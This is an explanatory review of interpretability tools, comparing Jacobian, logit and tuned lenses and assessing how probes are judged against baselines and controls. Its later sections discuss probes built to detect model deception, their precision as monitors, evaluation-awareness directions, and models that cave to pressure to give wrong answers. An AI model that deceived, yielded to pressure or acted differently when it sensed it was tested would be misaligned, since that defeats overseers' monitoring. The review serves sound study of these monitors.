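J is the average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(layer, t) over texts, positions t, and positions t′ from t onwards. Averaging removes effects specific to one text and keeps those that a direction usually has. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 texts of 128 tokens. For a vector with 5,000 components, this takes five million backward passes, though a computer can run many of them together.

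The published code differs slightly from the formula. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* reports that the code adds up the effects on later positions instead of averaging them, and skips the first 16 positions of each text because their vectors have unusual statistics. Adding gives more weight to tokens near the start of a text, since they have more later positions to influence. Multiplying the whole matrix by a constant, by contrast, would make practically no difference because the normalisation cancels it.

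No computation remains after the last layer, so changing one component of the hidden state there changes that component of the output by the same amount and no other. The Jacobian is therefore the identity matrix, I. A tuned lens also has nothing to correct there, because A = I and b = 0 reproduce the output exactly. Slightly further back, the Jacobian is still close to I. Each layer adds an update to h, so its Jacobian is I plus the sensitivity of that update, and these extra terms dominate only after many layers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model they tested, Gurnee and colleagues measured effects on the second-to-last layer, so their matrix reaches the identity one layer sooner.

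### Recovering steps the model never writes

Gurnee and colleagues tested the lenses on six sets of prompts. To answer each prompt, the model has to work out a known concept that appears neither in the prompt nor in its answer. *R-Lens*, which tests a modified Jacobian lens on similar prompts, gives examples of five types:

| Type | Example | Hidden concept |
|---|---|---|
| Several steps of recall | "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is" | Mars |
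| Another language | The Spanish for "the opposite of 'big' is" | small |
| Association | A woman can't buy groceries without strangers filming her | fame |
| Spelling mistake | "our favorite resturant" | restaurant |
| Poetry | The first line of a couplet, ending in "fog" | dog |

The sixth type is arithmetic with several operations. For (3 + 4) × 2, the hidden concept would be 7.

A lens recovers a concept "at k" if the concept's token is among the lens's top k tokens at any layer. The share of concepts recovered is *pass@k*. Gurnee and colleagues plotted pass@k against the logarithm of k and took the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens scores 1 if it always ranks the concept first. If k ran from 1 to 1,000, a concept with a best rank of 10 would contribute 2/3, and one with a best rank of 100 would contribute 1/3.

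The Jacobian lens had the largest area on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for recall and association and substantial for the other four. The tuned lens came last overall and recovered almost nothing for association and poetry. In both of those sets, the researchers read the lens at a full stop or a line break, where the next token carries little information about the hidden concept. A lens trained to predict the next token could hardly do well there, so the test's design partly explains the tuned lens's failure. The logit lens is not trained this way, so it is the more informative reference.

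Counting a success at any layer also makes the test lenient. Gurnee and colleagues report on 25 layers, so a lens has 25 chances to succeed. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the right token would appear in the top 10 of at least one of 25 independent random lists 0.25% of the time, and in the top 1,000 of at least one about 22% of the time. A random reference is therefore more important for the part of the area that comes from large values of k than for the part that comes from small ones.

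*The Jacobian lens*, a chapter of an online course, reran the original prompts on another model and found that the Jacobian lens beat identity transport on all six sets. For spelling mistakes, the area was 0.781 for the Jacobian lens and 0.432 for identity transport, which gives the lens a skill of (0.781 − 0.432) / (1 − 0.432), or 0.61.

Gurnee and colleagues found that the lens beat both other lenses when fitted on as few as ten prompts, and improved only modestly with more. This makes it harder to justify a weak reference by pointing to limited resources, since a researcher who can compare ten settings of a lens can also run the logit lens, which needs no fitting.

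### A skill that changes sign

On next-token prediction, the order is almost reversed. Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens was closest to the model's output at every depth. The Jacobian lens was the worst of the three through most of the network, with a higher KL divergence than the logit lens. Skill here is 1 minus the ratio of a lens's divergence to the logit lens's, so the Jacobian lens has negative skill at those depths, although it has positive skill at recovering hidden concepts in the same model.

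Gurnee and colleagues call this "a feature rather than a defect". They argue that the Jacobian lens was not meant to predict the output, and that the directions that best predict it are not the ones the model computes with. Choosing a favourable target would be a weak defence on its own, so they also tested whether changing the activations along each lens's directions changed the answer.

One test removed the part of the activation along the direction for a hidden concept, such as "Mars". On recall questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction changed the output about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as removing either of the other lenses' directions. Another test swapped two concepts, such as "spider" and "ant" in a question about how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and checked whether the top answer changed from 8 to 6. Swaps along the Jacobian lens's directions worked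 substantially more often on all three sizes of Claude.

The exchange test is better evidence because an exchange has to produce one particular new answer. Removing a direction can alter the output simply because it removes a large part of the vector, and removing a direction built from sensitivities to the output is almost certain to be disruptive. Nanda (2026), in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, discusses in detail an objection to the exchange test. If the direction for "France" resembles the direction for "Paris", exchanging countries may just be a clumsy way of exchanging capitals. But Gurnee and colleagues found that, in the middle layers, exchanging the hidden concept worked much better than exchanging the answer. Nanda, an interpretability researcher who wrote the review at Anthropic's request, found that persuasive.

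Another experiment controlled for the size of the change. Gurnee and colleagues obtained a direction for each concept without using a lens, by recording the model's activations when they asked it to talk about the concept. They then split the direction into a part made of 16 Jacobian-lens directions, which held only 6–7% of its variance, and the remainder. They scaled both parts to the same length and used each to replace the item the model was about to name, such as a sport. The Jacobian-lens part put the new item among the top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. Some of this gap is explained by the lens's construction, because its directions tend to raise the probability of a word, but that doesn't explain why so small a share of the variance has so much of the effect.

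The defence therefore holds for claims about hidden steps in the models tested. It does not justify reading the lens's top token as the model's provisional answer, because the lens does worse on that target than leaving the hidden state unchanged.

### Why a Jacobian and a regression give different answers

Nanda explains the tuned lens's tendency to skip steps by comparing what the two lenses measure. The tuned lens uses regression to predict, from the current hidden state, what the model will have computed by the last layer, while the Jacobian lens measures which outputs would become more likely if a concept were slightly stronger in that state.

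Suppose that, for the question about the currency of the country where Mount Fuji stands, the residual stream has only two components, "Japan" and "yen". At an early layer, "Japan" is 1 in half the texts and 0 in the rest, and "yen" is always 0. A later layer adds 1 to "yen" whenever "Japan" is above 0.5. A regression predicts that the final "yen" equals the early "Japan", so it outputs both concepts when only "Japan" is present. The Jacobian measures the effect of tiny changes, and moving "Japan" from 1 to 1.01, or from 0 to 0.01, doesn't cross the threshold. "Yen" therefore doesn't change, the Jacobian is the identity, and the lens outputs only "Japan".

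Real layers respond more gradually, so the Jacobian will include some of the later computation. The example also shows that this argument is incomplete. It explains why the Jacobian lens beats the tuned lens, but not why it beats identity transport, because the logit lens also outputs only "Japan" in this case.

Nanda suggests that most of the Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens comes from looking further ahead. In a sentence about Michael Jordan's sport, a model retrieves "basketball" when it reaches the name "Jordan", even though the word probably won't come until a little later. The logit lens decodes the hidden state as a prediction of the next token, while the Jacobian lens also includes effects on later tokens. Nanda notes that versions of the Jacobian lens restricted to the current position scored only slightly higher than the logit lens in the original tests. Gurnee and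 colleagues found those versions visibly clearer in earlier layers, but this would barely affect a score based on the best layer.

Measurements on open models suggest that each later position contributes little by itself. Elie reports in *J-space, open models* that at most a quarter of a small change's immediate effect reaches the next position, and only 3–6% in the deepest layers. Elie is not a specialist and let an AI agent run most of the experiments, so the exact figures may be inaccurate. Such small effects are compatible with Nanda's explanation, because the published code adds them up over the many later positions in a 128-token text.

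If this explanation is right, scoring the Jacobian lens on the next token is like scoring a seasonal forecast on tomorrow's weather. The baseline would also need to change, and a fair one might be a regression from the early vector to the tokens in the next hundred positions, which would predict equally far ahead without using Jacobians.

### The tuned lens as a climatology forecast

Gurnee and colleagues found that in roughly the first third of the network, the tuned lens and the logit lens gave very different token lists, even though their directions for individual tokens had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means identical. Those directions depend only on A, so the difference had to come from the bias, b. When the researchers removed b, the KL divergence between the two lenses fell almost to zero.

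So in those layers A is practically the identity, and the tuned lens's better predictions come from a vector that is the same for every text, much as a weather forecast can beat persistence by using the climatological average. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the lens "is ignoring the input".

Their wording is slightly too strong, because when A = I the sum h + b still includes the text's own vector, h. How much h contributes depends on the length of b. If b is three times as long as h and at right angles to it, h supplies one tenth of the squared length of the sum. The normalisation then rescales the sum to a standard size, so adding the bias shrinks h's contribution. This resembles damped persistence with a heavy weight on the long-run average. Scoring the bias alone would show how much of the early-layer accuracy does not depend on the text.

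That check matters whenever someone uses a tuned lens to argue that a model has already settled on an answer in its early layers, because the lens may be showing tokens that are common everywhere. In the middle of the network, the tuned lens's output clearly depends on the prompt, so the criticism doesn't apply there. When the model had to name the colour of Mars, the tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through, while the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red".

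### Tests on open models

Nanda and two colleagues repeated the tests on Alibaba's open model Qwen 3.6 27B. They fitted the lens on 25 texts, wrote new prompts that suited the model's abilities, and added two baselines alongside the logit lens, the token for the final answer and the Chinese token for the hidden concept. If the hidden step is "France" and the answer is "Paris", exchanging "France" should change the answer more effectively than exchanging "Paris". If it doesn't, the experiment may only have nudged the output. The Chinese token tests whether a model trained on a lot of Chinese stores the concept under its Chinese name.

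The readouts were scored by the harmonic mean of their ranks, which rewards occasional successes. For example, ranks of 1 and 1,000 have a harmonic mean of about 2.

| Prompt type | Outcome on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Another language | Replicated, both for reading the concept and for exchanging it |
| Spelling mistakes | Replicated |
| Association | Low scores, but Nanda counts it as a success |
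| Several steps of recall | Looked weak but real, until exchanging the answer proved better throughout |
| Poetry | Failed |
| Arithmetic | Failed |

An extra reference changed the conclusion of the recall experiment. Exchanging the hidden concept seemed to work compared with no intervention, but it had negative skill compared with exchanging the answer. Nanda's explanation is that the questions were too easy and contained many pairs like France and Paris, whose directions are closely related. This is plausible because Claude passed the same check, but nobody has tested it with harder questions on Qwen.

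Which words are associated with a passage is a matter of judgement, but the dataset accepted only one correct word per passage. Nanda says that relevant words ranked well above the rest in the examples he inspected. He says the failures on poetry and arithmetic may be due to mistakes in the experiment or to a weaker model. Only two of the six prompt types replicated clearly, but he still considers the core claims replicated, partly because other experiments worked, including some in which the model had to hold a concept in mind.

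One example of success comes from *J-Space* (2026), a tutorial that gives Google's 34-layer Gemma-3-4B a sentence about the animal that spins webs. The Jacobian lens lists "spiders" at layer 21 and ranks it first at layers 22 to 24, while "spider" doesn't appear in the logit lens's list until after layer 26. Because the logit lens, which uses identity transport, also finds the concept, the two lenses would get similar scores in this case if success at any layer counted.

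*Silent Dissent* has the best-controlled comparison. It asked questions such as "What is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located?", then had scripted AI agents insist on a wrong answer. For cases where the model gave in, it measured how often each lens put the unspoken country (here, Spain) among its top 100 tokens, and subtracted the rate for an unrelated entity that appeared nowhere in the conversation. This removes credit for entities that rank high whatever the text. The study also fixed the layers and hypotheses before running the tests. In the skill scores below, 1 is perfect.

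| Model | Jacobian lens | Logit lens | Skill | Jacobian lens's lead without the top-100 cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.84 | Remains |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.22 | Disappears |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.20 | Reverses slightly |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.03 | Remains |

The last column directly compares the rank of the right entity with the rank of the unrelated one. In Gemma, the logit lens separated the two slightly better than the Jacobian lens, but it placed both further down the list. Because of the cut-off, that difference in position gave the Jacobian lens a skill of 0.20. This is a real advantage for someone who reads only the top of the list, but it doesn't show that the Jacobian lens contains more information about the hidden entity.

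The choice of layers also favours the Jacobian lens in some rows. For Qwen3.6-27B and Llama, the researchers chose layers where it had beaten the logit lens on a separate set of questions. Those rows can therefore show whether it stays ahead when the model gives in, but not whether it is better in general. For Gemma, they chose the layers without looking at the logit lens and predicted no difference, so the positive result there is harder to dismiss.

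None of these tests shows much success in early layers. *R-Lens* suggests that the Jacobian lens may be the cause, because errors build up as it calculates backwards through many layers. The paper's new lens holds some terms constant in the backward pass, such as the scaling factor in each normalisation, and is otherwise the same. It put more hidden concepts in its top ten than the Jacobian lens did on every model except the smallest of each of the two types tested, and the gap grew with model size. At the word "Verona", the new lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, where the Jacobian lens ranked it below 1,000.

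This is good evidence that the older lens was missing something, but it doesn't prove, as they claim, that early layers hold concepts a lens can read. A table of the words that most often accompany "Verona" would also produce "Italy", without any access to the model. In the first few layers, where the residual stream still mostly encodes the current token, such a table is the natural climatology baseline and may be harder to beat than either lens.

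### GPT-2 and the common-token problem

The Jacobian lens did worst on GPT-2. A self-described beginner compared it with the logit lens on the small (124 million parameters) and medium (355 million) versions, scoring each lens by the rank it gave the model's own next token on 60 prompts. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers of the small model and at 22 of 23 layers of the medium one, and virtually tied at the other. In the small model, the logit lens had median ranks between 1 and 43, while the Jacobian lens's were in the thousands in the early layers.

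A programming error is unlikely to be the cause. Replacing the Jacobian with the identity reproduced the logit lens exactly, and the computed sensitivities matched the effect of actually changing the activations. Fitting on 150 texts instead of 30 made little difference. Skipping the first 32 positions of each text improved the average early-layer rank from 8,320 to 408, but that was still far behind.

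Most of this agrees with Gurnee and colleagues, who also found that the Jacobian lens was worse than the logit lens at predicting the next token. The beginner didn't test hidden concepts, so the experiment can't contradict their main result. The one new unfavourable finding is that, at layer 9 of the small model, the Jacobian lens also did worse than the logit lens on the tokens one to five positions ahead, by 8 to 9 natural-log units. A gap of 8 means the logit lens gave the right token a probability about 3,000 times higher. So on GPT-2 the Jacobian lens seems to lack its supposed strength of looking ahead, at least for the exact words that follow.

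GPT-2 may be a model on which persistence is hard to beat. The logit lens was discovered on GPT-2, but *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* reports that it fails entirely on BLOOM and OPT, two other model families. Another hobbyist's experiment suggests that GPT-2 also uses hidden steps less than Qwen3 does. The Jacobian lens showed the intermediate concept in 13 of the 22 two-step questions that the two GPT-2 models answered correctly, but swapping it for another never changed the top answer. In three small Qwen3 models, the swap worked in 32 of 73 cases.

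The comparison on GPT-2 also revealed a problem with scoring lenses by rank. The model's final step adds a constant that favours common tokens, and its correlation with the logarithm of token frequency was 0.66. Both lenses use that step. Removing the constant changed the median ranks at the earliest layer as follows:

| | With the constant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 43 | 910 |
| Jacobian lens | 2,759 | 40,992 |

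GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a random ordering would give a median rank of about 25,000. Without the constant, the logit lens is still much better than random at this layer, and the Jacobian lens is worse than random. Removing the constant didn't change which lens did better at any layer, but much of the logit lens's apparent accuracy came from favouring common tokens. A lens can therefore contain a climatology forecast even when its own bias b is zero.

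This problem produced a false win in a further test, where keeping only the largest 1% of entries in the Jacobian matrix made the lens beat identity transport at seven of 11 layers. Only nine different tokens ranked first across the 60 prompts, all of them generic, such as commas and spaces. The remaining entries mostly reflected a few components of the residual stream that have extreme values in GPT-2 regardless of the text. The lens would have had no skill against a fixed list of common tokens, so including that baseline would have revealed the false win.

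Other models show milder forms of the same fault. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* used lenses to decode the difference between a model's weights before and after it was trained to bring up whales. Switching from the logit lens to the Jacobian lens improved the typical rank of the best whale-related word across layers from 48 to 7, but worsened its rank in a list combining all layers from 28 to 43. The Jacobian lens had raised the same unrelated words in layer after layer, so they ranked above the whale words in the combined list. A refined version, the J++-lens, put a whale word first in that list. It averages the Jacobian separately over eight clusters of similar activations and reduces the weight of clusters that give incoherent lists, but it needs labelled questions for fitting.

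The text used to fit a lens can also affect which tokens it ranks highest. *Sparse Readout Prism* reports that lenses fitted on English and on Chinese text indicated different languages for the same hidden state. Nanda has a similar worry about the finding that Claude works through foreign-language prompts in English. If English tokens have longer unembedding vectors, their scores vary more and they reach the top of the list more often. Subtracting each token's average score over unrelated texts would be a simple way to check.

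### Do random maps do as well?

Pettyjohn and colleagues compressed a tuned lens for GPT-2 small to its best 64-dimensional approximation, which raised its final-layer KL divergence by 54%. Projecting the lens onto 64 random dimensions raised the divergence more than tenfold. The fitted directions clearly matter for prediction, but this comparison can't show that fitting was worthwhile, because a random projection also discards most of the vector that identity transport keeps.

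In *J-Space*, Gurnee and colleagues estimated how many concepts are active at once by adding Jacobian-lens directions to a reconstruction of the activation until the next one helped less than a random direction of the same size. In the middle layers, they typically stopped at about 25 directions, which together explained at most about 10% of the activation's variance beyond what the random directions explained. The lens did better than chance here, but it doesn't capture most of what is in the residual stream.

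*Silent Dissent* tested whether adding the direction of the right country or city would restore a model's original answer after it had given in. It compared the results with those from adding an unrelated entity's direction or random directions.

| Direction added | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| The right entity | 41% | 19% |
| An unrelated entity | 8% | 9% |
| Random | 6% | 5% |

The right direction has a skill of 0.36 against the unrelated entity in the smaller Qwen model and 0.11 in the larger one, where the confidence intervals meet. The researchers picked the best strength after seeing the results, which favours the right entity. The same intervention had no effect in Gemma or Llama, although adding the original answer's direction worked in all four models.

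In one published case, the lens's directions did no better than random ones. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) studied whether Llama-3.1-8B adopts a value that someone shows it during an arithmetic problem. The researchers took activations from one run where the model adopted the value and one where it didn't, then swapped either the part that Jacobian-lens directions could describe or everything else. Swapping the part the lens could describe left the acceptance rate at 45–47%, whether they used five directions or 200. Swapping random subspaces or randomly chosen Jacobian-lens directions also had no effect, while swapping everything else reduced the acceptance rate to zero. For this behaviour, the information that determined the model's choice was entirely in the part of the activation that the lens doesn't show.

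## Do probes beat majority guessing, random labels and untrained networks?

Researchers can train a probe on any property for which they have labelled examples, whereas a lens can show only what it can turn into tokens. Recent probes easily beat random labels. Untrained networks are a harder baseline, and in one older set of tests they did as well as trained networks on some properties.

### Training a probe

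Suppose researchers want to detect deception. They collect transcripts in which they know whether the model was lying, run the model on each one, and store the residual-stream vector h from a chosen layer. A *linear probe* computes

label probabilities = softmax(A h + b)

and training adjusts the matrix A and the bias b until the correct labels get high probabilities. The language model itself doesn't change. With only two labels, the probe amounts to one direction in the residual stream and a threshold. A *multilayer perceptron*, or MLP, puts one or more layers of nonlinear units between h and the labels, so it can learn more complicated rules. Either kind can also take the features of a sparse autoencoder as input instead of h. The researchers then score the probe on transcripts that it didn't see in training.

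*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), a paper on detecting deception, trains its probes in a typical way. It averages the layer-20 vectors over every token of the response except the last five, rescales each component to a standard size, and penalises large weights. When the training and test transcripts came from the same dataset, the probes scored at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

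A score that high has at least three possible explanations. The model may represent deception. The probe may have learned to do the task on its own from its many examples, using h only as a record of the text. Or the text may contain a cue that reveals the label, for instance if all the deceptive transcripts share a style of prompt.

### When one conversation in a hundred is deceptive

Comparing a probe with the majority class can't separate those explanations, but it shows whether a good-looking accuracy means anything. Take an invented company that monitors 10,000 conversations, of which 100 are deceptive:

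| | Deceptive | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| **Not flagged** | 20 | 9,720 | 9,740 |
| **Total** | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The probe is right 9,800 times out of 10,000, or 98%. Always saying "no" is right 9,900 times, or 99%. The probe makes 200 errors and the baseline makes 100, so the probe's skill is 1 − 200/100, or −1.

Like Finley's forecasts, though, the probe's flags do carry real information. Their *precision*, the share of flagged conversations that are actually deceptive, is 80/260, or 31%, compared with 1% for flagging at random. A reviewer who reads only flagged conversations would find a deceptive one in about every three, instead of one in every hundred.

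*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive conversation higher than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting as half. Always answering "no" ties every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5. For a yes-or-no flag, AUROC equals (1 + Peirce score)/2. The Peirce score here is 0.80 − 0.018 = 0.782, so the AUROC is 0.89.

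AUROC doesn't depend on how common deception is, which makes it useful for comparing probes but a poor guide to the reviewer's workload. If the probe keeps the same hit rate and false-alarm rate, the other measures change as follows:

| Share deceptive | Probe's accuracy | Accuracy of always "no" | AUROC | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89% | 50% | 0.89 | 98% |
| 1% | 98% | 99% | 0.89 | 31% |
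| 0.1% | 98.2% | 99.9% | 0.89 | 4% |

This probe would look nearly faultless on a test set with equal numbers of honest and deceptive conversations, but when only one conversation in a thousand is deceptive, it raises about 23 false alarms for each deceptive conversation it catches. Anyone who plans to use a probe as a monitor therefore needs to know its precision at a realistic rate of deception as well as its AUROC.

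### Networks that had learned nothing

Researchers compared probes on trained and untrained networks before today's language models existed. In *What you can cram into a single vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) used ten tasks to probe sentence encoders, networks that turn a sentence into one vector. They trained MLP probes on 100,000 sentences per task. One of the encoders was a *bidirectional LSTM*, an older kind of network that reads a sentence in both directions. For five of the tasks, the table compares a version of this encoder with random weights to one trained to translate English into German.

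| Task | Majority class | Untrained | Trained | Skill against majority | Skill against untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall phrase structure | 5.0% | 71.8% | 82.2% | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Singular or plural subject | 50.0% | 85.8% | 90.9% | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| Tense of the main verb | 50.0% | 89.2% | 90.5% | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| Whether someone has replaced a word | 50.0% | 73.3% | 73.4% | 0.47 | 0.00 |
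| Which of 1,000 words it contains | 0.5% | 88.8% | 56.0% | 0.56 | −2.93 |

The probes look equally successful on the first three tasks when compared with majority guessing, but comparison with the untrained network shows that training contributed much less to the result for tense.

The network's weights were random, but its input word vectors came from fastText, which learns one fixed vector per word from a large body of text. Simply averaging the fastText vectors in a sentence gave 89.1% on tense. In 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb's tense was also the most common tense in the sentence, so the other verbs usually indicated the main verb's tense.

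Averaging scored only 54.2% on replaced words, so the random network did add something on this task. Conneau and colleagues suspected a bias in the architecture but couldn't say what it was. Six of the seven trained versions scored between 73.2% and 73.6%, about the same as the untrained one. The negative skill in the last row is not a defect, because learning to translate can make a network discard some of the exact wording, and a random network has not been trained to discard anything in particular.

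In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) found that whether a probe beats these baselines depends on how many examples it is trained on. Their MLP probes labelled words by part of speech. They also tried a lookup table that gives each word its most frequent tag.

| Probe's training data | Lookup table | Untrained network, first layer | Best trained network |
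|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 89.9% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| 1% of it | 81.8% | 74.5% | 94.8% |

With all the data, the untrained network is the harder reference to beat, and the trained network's skill against it is 0.52. With 1% of the data, the lookup table is harder to beat, and the trained network's skill against it is 0.71. Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe with plenty of examples memorises combinations of neighbouring words and their tags. To test this, they trained probes to name a nearby word from h, and the probes did better on untrained networks than on any trained one. This supports their explanation, so an untrained network is a fair reference only if its probe gets as many examples as the trained network's probe.

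### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, directly measured how well probes memorise. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, drawn with the same frequencies as the real ones. If "dog" is assigned "adverb", it counts as an adverb in every sentence, in both training and testing. No language model could have learned these tags from text, so a probe that reproduces them must have memorised each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang call this a *control task* and define *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

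They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model built from LSTMs:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The four probes score almost the same on the real tags, but the large MLPs learn the random tags almost as well as the real ones. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the MLP with one hidden layer did slightly better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). Shrinking the hidden layer reliably helped, but dropout, a popular way of discouraging memorisation by switching off random units during training, did not.

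Selectivity resembles a skill score, but its two accuracies come from different tasks, so it is better understood as a measure of the probe's capacity to memorise. The 71.2% is the linear probe's accuracy on random labels, not a simple method's accuracy on the real tags. Zhang and Bowman's lookup table, a simple method, gets about 90% of the real tags right on text from the same newspaper corpus, so the linear probe's skill against it is only about 0.7.

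Selectivity can still help explain why two networks get nearly the same accuracy. A linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network that used ELMo's word vectors, a skill of 0.08 relative to the untrained network. Selectivity was 31.4 for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained one. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probe on the trained layer relied less on recognising individual words and more on something ELMo had learned. This is plausible, but the control task shows only that words are harder to recognise in that layer, not what the probe used instead.

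### Is a more powerful probe a worse one?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that probes should be weak. They treat probing as an estimate of how much information the vectors R carry about a tag T:

information = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the average number of bits needed to state the tag, and H(T | R) is the average number still needed by someone who knows the vector. A probe's average log loss cannot be lower than H(T | R), so on average a probe can only underestimate the information. The most accurate probe gives the closest estimate, whatever its size. Pimentel and colleagues also ask why memorisation should count against a probe, since learning a language involves a lot of it.

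Pimentel and colleagues accept that their argument has an awkward consequence. If BERT gives every sentence a different set of vectors, someone could in principle recover the sentence from them, so the vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. From a perfect probe, we would then learn about English and nothing about BERT. The same holds for an untrained network that keeps sentences distinct, which helps explain why untrained networks are hard to beat. The interesting question is then how easily a probe can extract the information, which they leave to others.

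They used fastText vectors, which represent a word but not its context, as the reference. For grammatical relations between English words, the initial uncertainty was 4.48 bits. FastText reduced it to 1.00 and BERT to 0.45. They report the difference of 0.55 bits as 12% of the original uncertainty. The skill score is much higher, at 1 − 0.45/1.00 = 0.55, because only one bit of uncertainty remained after fastText. But on parts of speech, BERT beat fastText in only five of eleven languages, and in Turkish its skill was −0.57. Perfect probes could not produce a negative value, so some of the shortfall must come from training probes on limited data.

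Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, do measure ease of extraction. They imagine that Alice must send a list of labels to Bob, who already has the vectors:

1. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without compressing them.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on those labels.
3. Alice uses the probe's predictions to compress the next batch. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so good predictions are cheap.
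4. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the labels.

The total number of bits is the *description length*. A pattern that a probe can learn from few examples gives a short message, while one that it has to memorise gives a long one. With a large MLP on ELMo, description length separated real tags from Hewitt and Liang's random ones much better than accuracy did:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
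|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags but needed far more data to learn them. Of the ten probe designs that Voita and Titov tried at that layer, eight were more accurate on the random tags, but none gave them a shorter description length.

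Their case against accuracy is weaker for untrained networks. On another set of part-of-speech labels, a probe on ELMo's first layer scored 97.8%, and one on a randomised ELMo scored 95.7%. Dividing the 2.1-point gap by the 4.3 points between the randomised network's score and 100% gives a skill of 0.49, which is enough to reveal the difference here. The description lengths, 192 and 294 kilobits, give a skill of 0.35.

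Neither approach settled how to choose a probe. *Pareto Probing* (2020) argues that researchers should report the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity, because they can game either one if they report it alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a probe made by prompting the language model scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. By selectivity, it would have been the worst probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions whether success on a control task comes solely from the probe.

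### Properties that a network encodes but doesn't use

Even a probe that beats all these baselines shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained one network on sentences in various tenses and another on only past-tense sentences, so that tense could not help the second network decide. A probe for tense scored 82.93% on the first network and 82.79% on the second.

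Most of this information came from pretrained word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, the two scores fell to 63.75% and 63.07%, still above the 50% from guessing. They also trained a network to check whether two strings began with the same letter, and inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. Although the "c" was irrelevant to the task, a probe could tell well above chance whether a string contained it.

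A deception monitor can work even if the model never uses the information the monitor reads, but a claim that the model uses its own representation of deception before answering needs evidence from an intervention. The obvious intervention is to delete the probe's direction and watch for a change in behaviour. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that deleting a single direction doesn't test whether the model needs the information, since a newly trained probe may find the same information along another direction.

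### Controls in 2026

Several papers from 2026 report random-label controls. *Knowing Before Answering* trained probes to classify the evidence retrieved for a model into one of three states. *To See or To Please* trained probes to tell whether a model that accepts images had received one. *Refit the Probe* used small symbolic tasks, including parity (tracking whether a count is odd or even).

| Paper | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Chance or simple baseline |
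|---|---|---|---|
| *Knowing Before Answering*, 13 models | 0.69–0.91 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| *To See or To Please*, 3 models | At least 0.99 at the best layer | 0.48–0.49 | 0.50 |
| *Refit the Probe*, parity | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

*The Model's Tell* (2026), which trains probes to detect attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions, reports AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.52 for shuffled labels.

Shuffling labels separately for each example is a weaker control than Hewitt and Liang's control task. The shuffled test labels have no connection with the training labels, so even a probe with unlimited memory will score at chance. In a control task, "dog" keeps its random tag in the test set, so memorising the tag raises the probe's score. Shuffling can expose a programming error, or a layer chosen by looking at the test results, but it can't show whether the probe learned the task itself.

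*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a more demanding random-label control. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer when the researchers patch it into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. The control therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. All 50 real probes outperformed the control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

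Random directions are the other common control. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for a direction that separates test prompts from ordinary use. Its trained probes had AUROCs of at least 0.7, while random directions stayed near 0.5 at every layer of six models, both on average and individually. The individual results are more informative, because high and low scores can cancel out in an average. Reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.8 into 0.2, and a random draw is equally likely to point either way. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) shows the spread by comparing each deception direction with 1,000 random ones on the same data.

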